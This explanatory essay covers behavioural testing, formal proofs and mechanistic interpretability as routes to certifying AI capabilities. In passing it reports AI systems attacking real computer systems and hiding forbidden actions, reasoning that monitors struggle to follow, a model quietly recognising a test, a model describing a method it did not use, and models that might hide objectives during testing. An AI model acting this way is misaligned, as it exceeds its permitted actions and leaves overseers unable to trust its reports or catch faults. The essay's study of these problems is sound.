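Asking more questions won't help if the evaluator can't recognise a failure. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formalises this by having the evaluator and the system each sort all possible inputs into groups, putting two inputs together if it can't tell them apart. The system must give the same answer to every input in one of its groups, so if two of them need different answers, it will get at least one wrong.

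In Mahran's example, the inputs are worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, so there are twenty kinds of solution. The evaluator sends a solution, and the system has to send back one that the evaluator can't distinguish from it. The table shows how three systems do if they cooperate, meaning they know what the evaluator looks for and try to pass.

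| System | Evaluator reads only the final answer | Evaluator also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the answer and the reasoning | passes | passes |
| Reads only the answer | passes | fails |
| Reads only the answer and mistakes 8 for 3 | fails | fails |

The third system gives the same reply whether the answer was 3 or 8, and one reply can't match both. The evaluator will notice this only after trying both. The second system can't tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning, but an evaluator who never reads the reasoning could ask any number of questions without finding out.

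Testing reveals a missing distinction only if the evaluator can draw that distinction and tests both sides of it. A system that passes every test draws at least all the distinctions the evaluator draws, but it may still miss others that the evaluator also misses. Asking the system about its blind spots doesn't help, since it can't report a difference it doesn't detect. A second evaluator helps only if they notice something the first one misses.

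An evaluator who uses tools can still test a system that is better than any human. People who were worse than KataGo at judging Go positions could see from the rules that it had lost. In Mahran's terms, the evaluator is then the person together with the rulebook.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, and its reply depends only on what it perceives.
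- Each pair of inputs is either distinguishable or not, with nothing in between.
- The evaluator tries every input. Mahran acknowledges that this is infeasible, and doesn't calculate how many questions it would take to find a confused pair.
- Any randomness in the replies stays fixed. Otherwise a system that confuses two inputs can get both right by luck, with a probability of up to a quarter. Repeating each question m times cuts this to at most 1 in 4ᵐ.

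A more serious limitation is that telling inputs apart is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word can tell all prompts apart, so under this theory it has no missing distinctions. The rule that never carries can also tell 27 + 35 from 27 + 25, but it still gets 27 + 35 wrong. Mahran says such errors are failures of competence, which the theory doesn't measure. The theory is mainly useful as a warning about evaluators, because a pass looks the same whether or not the evaluator can see the relevant difference.

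Mahran also concludes that behaviour alone can't prove an ability is absent unless the system cooperates.

### Where proof is possible

On a small enough task, a tester can simply try everything. At a million sums a second, checking every sum of two numbers would take:

| Length of the numbers | Possible sums | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 digits | 10,000 | a hundredth of a second |
| Up to 6 digits | 1 trillion | about 12 days |
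| Up to 10 digits | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |

The first two rows would be proof for an ordinary adding program. A language model that picks its words at random might give a different answer next time, so the tester also has to hold the randomness fixed. Even then, the proof covers only one set-up and one wording of the question, so it doesn't cover the same sum written with "plus" instead of "+".

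A mathematical proof can sometimes cover infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. For example, an artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, might receive two numbers x and y and output 2x − y + 1, or 0 if that is negative. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then 2x is at most 2 and −y is at most 0, so the output cannot exceed 3 for any of the infinitely many pairs in that range.

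Computers can do the same for small networks of such neurons. But each neuron may be on or off, so every added neuron can double the number of combinations, and 50 neurons can have about 10¹⁵. Some methods skip most of the combinations, but language models are vastly larger than the networks for which full proofs are practical. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argued that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design a system with it in mind. Nobody designs a language model's individual weights, because training sets them.

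A proof also needs an exact statement of what the system should do, such as "the output never exceeds 3". "The medical advice is sound" is not exact enough. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. For example, a correct proof about the network that steers a drone wouldn't cover errors caused by mud on the camera.

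It is often easier to prove that one answer is right than to prove that the system will always be right. If a system outputs that 8,051 is not prime and gives the factors 83 and 97, anyone can check this with one multiplication. Similarly, a program such as Lean can check much longer mathematical proofs if they are written in its formal language. The user then has to trust the checker but not the system that wrote the proof, and still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question.

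Blind spots are much less of a danger when users can check each answer, as they can with a proof, and reject any that fail, because the system's failures then leave them with no answer instead of a wrong one. But a thousand checked proofs don't guarantee that the system will be able to prove the next theorem. Most of what people ask of language models, such as summarising a meeting or diagnosing a rash, comes with no such check, so any assurance about it has to come from tests or from understanding the system's internals.

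## What can be learned by looking inside the system?

Anyone who could read the instructions of the addition rule that never carries could find the fault without checking any sums. A language model has no such instructions to read, only its internals, which are its weights and the values it computes from them for each input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these numbers what method the model follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

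### Probes, interventions and circuits

A researcher might want to know whether a small network that adds two-digit numbers correctly does so by carrying. The network computes hundreds of internal values for each sum, and none of them are labelled.

She might start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's internals. She runs the network on 1,000 sums, records its internal values, and notes which sums need a carry. She trains probes on 800 of the sums and tests them on the other 200. Suppose a probe can pick out nearly every sum that needs a carry using either of two internal values, A or B. This shows that the information is present in both. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier with access to the digits of the question might learn to work out the carry itself, in which case its success would not be evidence about the network.

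A causal intervention can show whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs 23 + 34, which needs no carry, and saves the value of A. She then runs 27 + 35 and swaps in the saved value partway through. If the network carries by means of A, the answer should fall from 62 to 52. She can also do the reverse, and she can try the same thing with B:

| Sum | Change made during the run | Answer |
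|---|---|---|
| 27 + 35 | none | 62 |
| 27 + 35 | A taken from 23 + 34 | 52 |
| 23 + 34 | A taken from 27 + 35 | 67 |
| 27 + 35 | B taken from 23 + 34 | 62 |

The network uses A to carry. B has no effect on the answer, although a probe reads it just as well.

To trace the whole chain, or circuit, that produces an answer, the researcher works backwards. She finds that the tens digit of the answer depends on A and the total of the two tens digits, and then that A depends on the two units digits. To check that nothing is missing, she replaces every value outside the circuit with its average over many sums. If the answers stay right, the circuit is enough to produce them, at least for the sums she tried.

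### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost completely how a small transformer did modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Here the numbers wrapped round at 113, so 60 + 80 gave 140 − 113 = 27. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them.

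The network quickly learned to answer every training question, but for a long time it did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By the end of training, the network was adding by rotation. It turned each number into an angle, added the two angles, and gave the highest score to the answer whose angle matched the total. It did this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, the number n becomes an angle of 360° × kn/113. For k = 14 and the question 60 + 80:

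- 14 × 60 = 840, which is 7 full turns of 113 with 49 left over. The angle is 360° × 49/113 = 156.1°.
- 14 × 80 = 1,120, which is 9 full turns with 103 left over. The angle is 328.1°.
- Together they make 484.2°, or 124.2° after taking off a full turn.
- 14 × 27 = 378, which is 3 full turns with 39 left over. The angle is 124.2°, so 27 matches.

The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

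cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Each possible answer c then gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and the total. The score is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else.

One frequency separates some answers badly. At k = 14, the answer 35 is only about 3° away from 27, because 14 × 8 = 112, almost exactly a full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, which have different near misses. This table gives all five equal weight for simplicity:

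| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 28 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network and its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. (Loss measures how far a network's predictions are from the right answers.) They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with short formulas made of sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change.

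The researchers could confirm that the finished network did modular addition without looking inside it, because they could try all 12,769 questions. Inspection was more useful earlier in training. The five frequencies began to take over after about 1,400 passes, but performance on unseen questions stayed poor for another 8,000. During that time, a tester with only the scores would have concluded that the network was memorising. That was accurate about what the network could reliably do then, but a poor guide to what it would soon be able to do. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, attributes the delay to the memorised answers, which interfered with the general method's output until further training removed them.

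*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same method in a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, and confirmed by changing the weights that the frequencies mattered. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that a 2023 study found algorithms that don't depend on trigonometric identities, in models without attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text). So two networks can do the same sums equally well by different methods, and an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

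### Arithmetic from partial rules

Training a network only on modular addition strongly favours learning it properly. Language models instead pick up arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less tidy method in four of them. The paper concentrates on the smaller version of Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, and uses 226 − 68 as its running example. The model treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one step, without written working.

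The researchers first ran the model on 226 − 68, replaced one component's values with those from an unrelated question such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. Only a few attention components mattered, and these copied the numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the text, where neurons in later layers produced the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the whole circuit with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance.

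They then used a probe to find where the answer first appears. The probe could read the answer reliably only at the last position, and only from about halfway through the network's layers. This pointed to the neurons in the second half of the network. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to get the sums right.

Most of these neurons follow simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. For each of the four operations, the researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to such patterns.

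Several such rules together can find the answer, though no single one can. In a made-up example, one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours those ending in 8, and a third favours those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a phrase similar to Block's bag of tricks. McDermott objected that nobody had listed tricks that would work, but Nikankin and colleagues have now done so, at least in part, for arithmetic on small numbers.

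Testers have much less reason to expect success on longer numbers from a model that uses partial rules than from one that borrows and carries, and any range of numbers that the rules cover poorly could be a blind spot. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment covers only answers given in one step. A model that writes out its working can carry digits in the text, regardless of how its neurons produce a one-step answer. The researchers also looked for the circuit using only questions the models had answered correctly, so it explains the models' successes better than their mistakes.

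Asking a model how it got its answer is no substitute for looking inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the total was roughly between 88 and 97, while another computed that the last digit was 5, which left 95 as the only possible answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the units and carrying the 1. That is a correct way to add, but it is not what the model had done, so a tester who accepted the description would have wrongly credited the model with using the school method.

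### From an explanation to a proof

An explanation of how a network works can also make it possible to prove how accurate the network is without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 tiny transformers that had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

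The networks all work in much the same way. They give more attention to larger numbers, then copy whatever they attend to most. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. A 40 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as a 30, so the 30 barely affects the answer.

The most direct proof runs a network on every input and counts the right answers. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network takes a weighted average of the numbers it attends to. If the network gets all the simpler versions of the input 12, 7, 40, 5 right, such as 12, 12, 40, 5 and 7, 7, 40, 5, it must also get the original right. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs containing at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation of how the network works. For example, they treat the attention pattern as if it depended only on the size of each number,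 and use the worst case for whatever that leaves out.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof using more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same proof without one mathematical refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |
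| The crudest of the short proofs | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

Every row describes the same networks. A guarantee of 70.2% means that the proof is too rough to rule out failure on the other 29.8%, not that a network actually fails there. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found this trade-off throughout, with shorter proofs giving looser guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

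The guarantees loosen because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose one part of a network adds some number x between −1 and 1 to a score, and another part always adds −x. The true total is always 0, but a proof that treats the two parts separately has to allow for −1 from each, or −2 in total. Real networks contain many small unexplained terms like these. When the researchers simplified several parts of a network at once, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice.

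A guarantee of this kind takes every input into account, whereas the rule of three leaves a chance that the tester drew a lucky sample. But the guarantee is only about average accuracy. A network proven to get at least 95.3% of inputs right may still fail on about one in twenty, and the proof doesn't identify which ones.

For lists of four numbers, trying every possible list is easy enough. The shorter proofs would show their advantage with longer lists. According to the researchers' formulas, going from four numbers to ten would multiply the computation needed to try every list by about 170 billion, but the computation needed for the three-number proof by only about six.

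The method is hard to apply to larger networks. These transformers had one layer and no neurons of the kind that did most of the arithmetic in Llama 3, and Gross and colleagues left bigger models and harder tasks to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use compact proofs, and presents the method as a way to grade explanations, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee. A useful proof about a full language model would need a far more complete explanation than the one Nikankin and colleagues have for arithmetic. Their circuit leaves 4% of the model's performance on a narrow task unexplained, and a proof would have to assume the worst about that 4%.

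### What an explanation can miss

The value B in the imaginary network has a counterpart in the real network that Nanda and colleagues studied. That network's first step encodes its two numbers at six frequencies, but only five play a significant part in the later steps. A probe could also read the numbers from the sixth, so someone who relied on a probe would have included it in their explanation of how the network works. But when the researchers removed the frequencies outside the main five from the network's output, its performance did not suffer.

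Some methods find patterns that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance, and parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such networks haven't learned anything, so the explanations must be artefacts of the method.

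This suggests a simple control like Pfungst's. A researcher who thinks a probe has found something can run the same analysis on a random network and check whether it gives the same result. It also helps to test a method on a case where the right answer is known, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did with Anthropic's tracing method.

More than one explanation may fit what a network has learned. For example, researchers first studied networks that had learned modular multiplication by applying the mathematical tool that had worked for addition. They found every frequency in use and concluded that the networks' method was different from the one used for addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed such a network with a tool suited to multiplication and found only a few frequencies in use and neurons that fell into clear groups.

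The network had turned multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a clock with 7 hours, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. A network can add exponents by rotation. Both analyses described the network's numbers correctly, but the first made a simple method look complicated.

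Two explanations can also predict the same answer to every question. A network that adds numbers might carry when the units digits total 10 or more. Or it might carry when the units digit it has written down is smaller than the first number's units digit. In 27 + 35, for example, 7 + 5 = 12, so it writes 2, and since 2 is less than 7 it carries. These two rules give the same result for every possible sum, so researchers can't tell them apart by questioning the network, but they can by intervening inside it. If a researcher changes the written digit from 2 to 8, a network using the first rule will still carry and one using the second won't. Méloux and colleagues call for more attention to this problem, which statisticians call identifiability. Before researchers report an explanation, they need to ask whether their evidence could single it out.

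Explaining one part of a network also provides no evidence about the other parts. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues examined, roughly 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were important only for that operation, so even a perfect explanation of addition would leave out much of how the models subtract.

Like ordinary testing, circuit tracing also depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. A component that is active only on rare inputs will do nothing while she traces common ones, so her circuit will appear complete without it. For example, tracing how KataGo evaluates groups of stones in normal games might produce an accurate explanation without revealing that it evaluates rings incorrectly. The proofs by Gross and colleagues avoid this problem because they start from the weights and count everything unexplained against the network, but this is also why their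 guarantees are so loose.

### The retreat from complete explanations

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more effort into work that should improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

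His reasons are mostly about urgency. Anthropic needs to understand misbehaviour in its current models and to catch it during training and use. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Reading what a model writes is also becoming a less reliable way to follow its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

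Difficulty was also a reason. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven hard, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such translations for some of its monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results. Neel Nanda, who had worked out how the small network adds on a circle, co-wrote the paper.

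*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal activity into words. The tool consists of two copies of the model under study. One writes a description of a set of internal values, and the other tries to rebuild the values from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt values are close to the originals, which encourages informative descriptions.

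During checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool produced descriptions suggesting that the model had recognised a test as a test without saying so. Behavioural evaluation would easily miss that. But the training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, and a misleading one could still help the second copy rebuild the values, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

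Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole networks. Many in the field had given up on studying single neurons because a neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly caused by weak tools and fixable problems in early networks. In one image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret until ordinary design improvements raised the share to at least 99%, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls his view a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with trillions of weights.

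In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some support from language models. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

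These results make single neurons look much more promising to study, but a network's method also depends on how its neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues found that most of the important neurons were easy to understand individually, but they still needed about 200 of them in each layer to explain how a model subtracts 68 from 226.

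## Must the internals be inspected to certify a capability?

No language model has been fully explained, so if certification required a full explanation, none could be certified today. Certifying a capability means vouching for it to people who didn't run the tests, such as a hospital that wants software to read its scans. The hospital needs to know how far the test results apply to its own patients' scans, which the testers never saw.

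### The case for inspection

Two systems with the same score can behave differently later. Barez and colleagues point out that one model may rely on features that hold up in new conditions while another relies on a brittle shortcut. A tester who sees only outputs may not learn which is which until something goes wrong in use. Testing the program that drops long carries on a thousand random sums would almost certainly not reveal the fault, but anyone who read its code would see it.

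Barez and colleagues therefore think inspection is needed for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. They also think it is needed to show that a model lacks a capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply a similar argument to regulation. They compiled 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and argue that these increasingly call for evidence that a model's outputs can't provide, such as evidence that it has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if outsiders can't reproduce the check behind it or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it.

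Both of these papers argue for looking inside, but they do not extend this argument to ordinary capabilities. They treat behavioural evidence as sufficient, and inspection as unnecessary, for showing that a model has a capability such as arithmetic.

"This model has no blind spot in arithmetic" is a claim of absence, so it needs more evidence than a claim that a capability is present. But the argument that a system may be hiding something doesn't apply here, because a system doesn't hide its blind spots. A better search exposed the trouble that KataGo, a Go program, has with rings of stones, without anyone explaining how its network worked.

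### Deutsch's demand for an explanation

The physicist David Deutsch has a deeper objection to behavioural tests, at least as tests of general intelligence. In an essay shortened for the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that people differ from everything else we know of because they can create new explanations, which they do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He thinks an AGI would have to do the same, so it is a mistake to picture one as a machine for turning experiences into behaviours.

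According to Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an AGI would be difficult to test because it would have "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output. A chess program has a fixed goal, so anyone can check whether it succeeds. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also choose not to, or invent another game halfway through. Deutsch also rejects the assumption that a program gets closer to being a person the longer it keeps a Turing-test judge unsure. The GPT-4.5 results support him, because a paragraph of instructions doubled its success in the Turing test without changing the model.

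His objection is weak against narrower claims, such as "adds twenty-digit numbers correctly", which a tester can check against a fixed criterion without a theory of thought.

Deutsch's argument doesn't favour inspection either. He says that without running an AGI, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. If he is right, an inspector with a perfect copy of the weights still couldn't certify in advance how a general intelligence would handle every problem.

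Deutsch has since accepted one kind of evidence, in a conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 September 2025 (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*). Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model would also have to tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*). Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations.

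Altman's test uses only a model's output, so Deutsch seems to object to behaviour without an explanation rather than to behavioural evidence as such. Physicists could check the theory themselves, but the model's story of how it found the theory is harder to trust, because a model can describe a method it didn't use. Anthropic's model did this when it claimed to have carried the 1 in an addition. Records of the work could confirm some of the story, and causal interventions might confirm more.

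Parts of Altman's test no longer seem far off. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for quantising gravity. It also reports that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. A candidate framework isn't yet a solution, and if people chose the problem, the model can't explain why it chose to work on it.

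### The case against requiring it

Harding and Sharadin define a capability by whether a system would succeed, regardless of how. Aviation authorities license pilots without scanning their brains, and hospitals let surgeons operate based on their training, exams and record.

A legal duty to explain a model could also do harm if it came before the tools for explaining models were ready. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but according to Seth and Sankarapu it sets no standard of accuracy or method of checking. They say that a picture of which words a model attended to would technically satisfy a permissive reading of the article, although it wouldn't support a strong claim about how the model works. A developer could produce such a picture for any model, good or bad.

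Aaronson has a different complaint, about people who bring up internals only after a machine has passed their test. He criticizes Penrose, who argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can see that certain rules are consistent, while a computer following those rules can't establish this. Aaronson liked that the challenge was what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "sword-in-the-stone test", a feat that people supposedly can perform and computers can't.

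A large enough lookup table could produce all the right outputs. Penrose replied that a computer might get the answers right by chance, without any understanding. Aaronson calls this a retreat to "murkier internal criteria". He asks why anyone should bother with the argument about what computers can output if somebody has to look inside the computer anyway.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, makes a related complaint about a "neverending shell game" in which critics promise to rethink their views when AI achieves some feat, but when it does, they say nobody ever doubted it and name another.

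This is a fair criticism of anyone who said that a pass would settle the question. It doesn't apply to a tester who says beforehand that a pass covers only inputs like those in the test and that a broader claim needs other evidence. Evaluators can avoid this criticism by writing down, before seeing any results, which claim a pass would support.

### Richer tests of behaviour

Inspection sometimes seems necessary only because tests record too little. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by listening and persuading, the other by making threats. Someone who looked only at the discount would rate them equally, but could tell them apart by watching them negotiate, without a brain scan.

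Cherep and colleagues want researchers to study AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, in the same way. That means recording what an agent does along the way, changing its surroundings and seeing how its actions change. They give two examples from simulated robots:

- Researchers restricted a controller so that it could only switch motors fully on or fully off. It matched ordinary controllers' scores on standard benchmarks, but such abrupt switching can damage a real machine. The pattern of actions reveals the problem, while the score doesn't.
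- A very simple walking program, which repeats a rhythm and ignores its sensors, competed well with trained neural networks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained networks got much worse and the simple program kept working.

These cases weaken the claim that only inspecting the internals can distinguish systems with equal scores. Such systems can still behave differently, and a better test can often find the difference. If two systems behaved identically on every possible input, a difference in mechanism wouldn't matter to someone who only wants the job done. In practice, it is difficult to find the inputs on which two systems differ.

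The walking program also shows what inspection can add. An engineer who knows that the program never reads its sensors can conclude that no sensor fault will affect its commands, including faults nobody has thought of. A tester would have to try the faults one at a time and could never be sure of having tried them all. Cherep and colleagues see their approach as complementary to interpretability, and one lesson they draw from the history of psychology is that studying only inputs and outputs limits understanding.

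### What a pilot's licence relies on

A flying test covers a tiny part of what a pilot will meet over a career, but it works because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. For example, the examiner knows that a candidate who lands well in light rain won't mistake the runway for a river because a yellow lorry is parked beside it, and so doesn't need to test for that.

Nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a new AI system. A person strong enough to beat Go professionals would see a ring closing around their stones, but KataGo didn't. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as people do, and that difference is also a reason to distrust exams built around human mistakes. A long series of similar models that had done as well in use as in testing would give some reason to trust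 the next one, though less if its developers had changed the design or the training.

The comparison also leaves out part of how licensing works. Airline pilots must pass regular medical examinations, which can include a recording of the heart's electrical activity, because a pilot with a dangerous heart condition could still fly a perfect test. Examiners can check for that condition without a theory of the whole brain. A similar approach seems reasonable for AI. Inspectors could look for known kinds of internal fault long before anyone can explain an entire model.

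### What inspection takes for granted

A mechanism found inside a model supports a claim about new inputs only if it is complete and still operates on those inputs. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may find a real pathway to an answer and miss others that contribute to it. Most current methods for tracing circuits also explain one token at a time, while a medical report may contain thousands. Disabling a component can mislead researchers because of the "hydra effect", in which other parts of the model make up for the loss.

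Suppose researchers trace a model on 1,000 sums and find that it carries digits correctly every time. They don't know that another part of the model, which handles dates, takes over when a sum such as 9 + 11 appears in a message about September. Their account of carrying is accurate, but a user who asks for a sum in such a message may still get a wrong answer. To discover this, the researchers would have to test sums in messages about dates or notice the second mechanism in the weights.

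Barez and colleagues note that when a model keeps learning after release, its test results describe an earlier version. A diagram of the model's circuits can also go out of date, because further training may change the mechanism.

A random sample therefore supports a claim about untested inputs if they come from the same source as the sample, so the mechanism is not the only possible support. For inputs from elsewhere, a mechanism is useful evidence, but researchers usually find it by studying a sample too.

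### Internals as evidence of reach

It is more defensible to treat internals as evidence of how far test results extend. To illustrate how much such evidence might help, suppose a model has got every short sum right. The tester thinks two explanations are equally likely. Either the model carries properly and would get 99% of long sums right, or it uses a patchwork of partial rules and would get 20% right.

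The tester now changes the value that seems to represent the carry. Suppose the answer would change as predicted 80% of the time if the model carries properly, and 10% of the time if it uses a patchwork. If the prediction succeeds, the chance that the model carries properly rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89.

The table compares this with a failed prediction, and with simply trying five long sums.

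| What the tester learns | Chance that the model carries properly | Expected share of long sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Short sums are right | 50% | 60% |
| The intervention also works as predicted | 89% | 90% |
| The intervention fails instead | 18% | 34% |
| No intervention, but five long sums are right | over 99.9% | 99% |

Five long sums are more informative than the intervention and take much less work. So when a tester can try the inputs in question, that is usually better than inspection. Inspection is more valuable when the inputs are dangerous or expensive to try, or when only an opponent would think of them. The last row also overstates the certainty, because the calculation includes only two kinds of model. A model that carries correctly except through long runs of nines would probably get all five sums right.

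If the same few components handle the carry in every column, there is more reason to expect the model to succeed on longer sums. Confidence should rise further if researchers use their explanation to predict which unfamiliar sums the model will get wrong, and the predictions prove correct. Confidence should fall if different neurons handle different ranges of numbers, as many do in the version of Llama 3 that Nikankin and colleagues studied, or if some component becomes active only on a rare kind of input. Testers can also use such a discovery to decide where to look next.

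A model's test results remain valid even if inspecting its internals turns up something discouraging. For example, a model that gets 99.9% of a large random sample of sums right is still reliable on sums from that source, even if it uses an ugly patchwork of rules. The patchwork is a reason to doubt its answers to other kinds of sums.

Outside evaluators often can't gather this evidence, because developers don't give them access to the internals. Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that regulations implicitly assume with the access that independent evaluators routinely get. The two didn't fully match in any of the seven laws and guidelines they examined most closely. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework that breaks broad principles into specific tests and questions, came closest. These ratings involve judgement, since the texts seldom state what access a check would need.

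They propose that developers extend their voluntary arrangements to include probes, causal interventions and comparisons of a model's internals before and after training. The comparisons could at least show evaluators that an earlier finding may no longer hold, though these methods wouldn't explain a whole model.

The amount of inspection needed to certify a capability depends on what the certificate is meant to guarantee. The last column of the table below is about large language models unless an entry mentions a smaller system.

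| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Is inspection needed? | Can anyone meet it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on inputs like these | Fresh questions drawn at random from the same source, with reliable marking | No | Yes, down to the failure rate that testers can afford to measure |
| Succeeds on all inputs of this kind | A check of every input, or a proof that covers them all | Not if testers can try every input; otherwise yes, because a proof has to start from the weights | Only for small ranges in a fixed set-up, and for simple properties of small networks |
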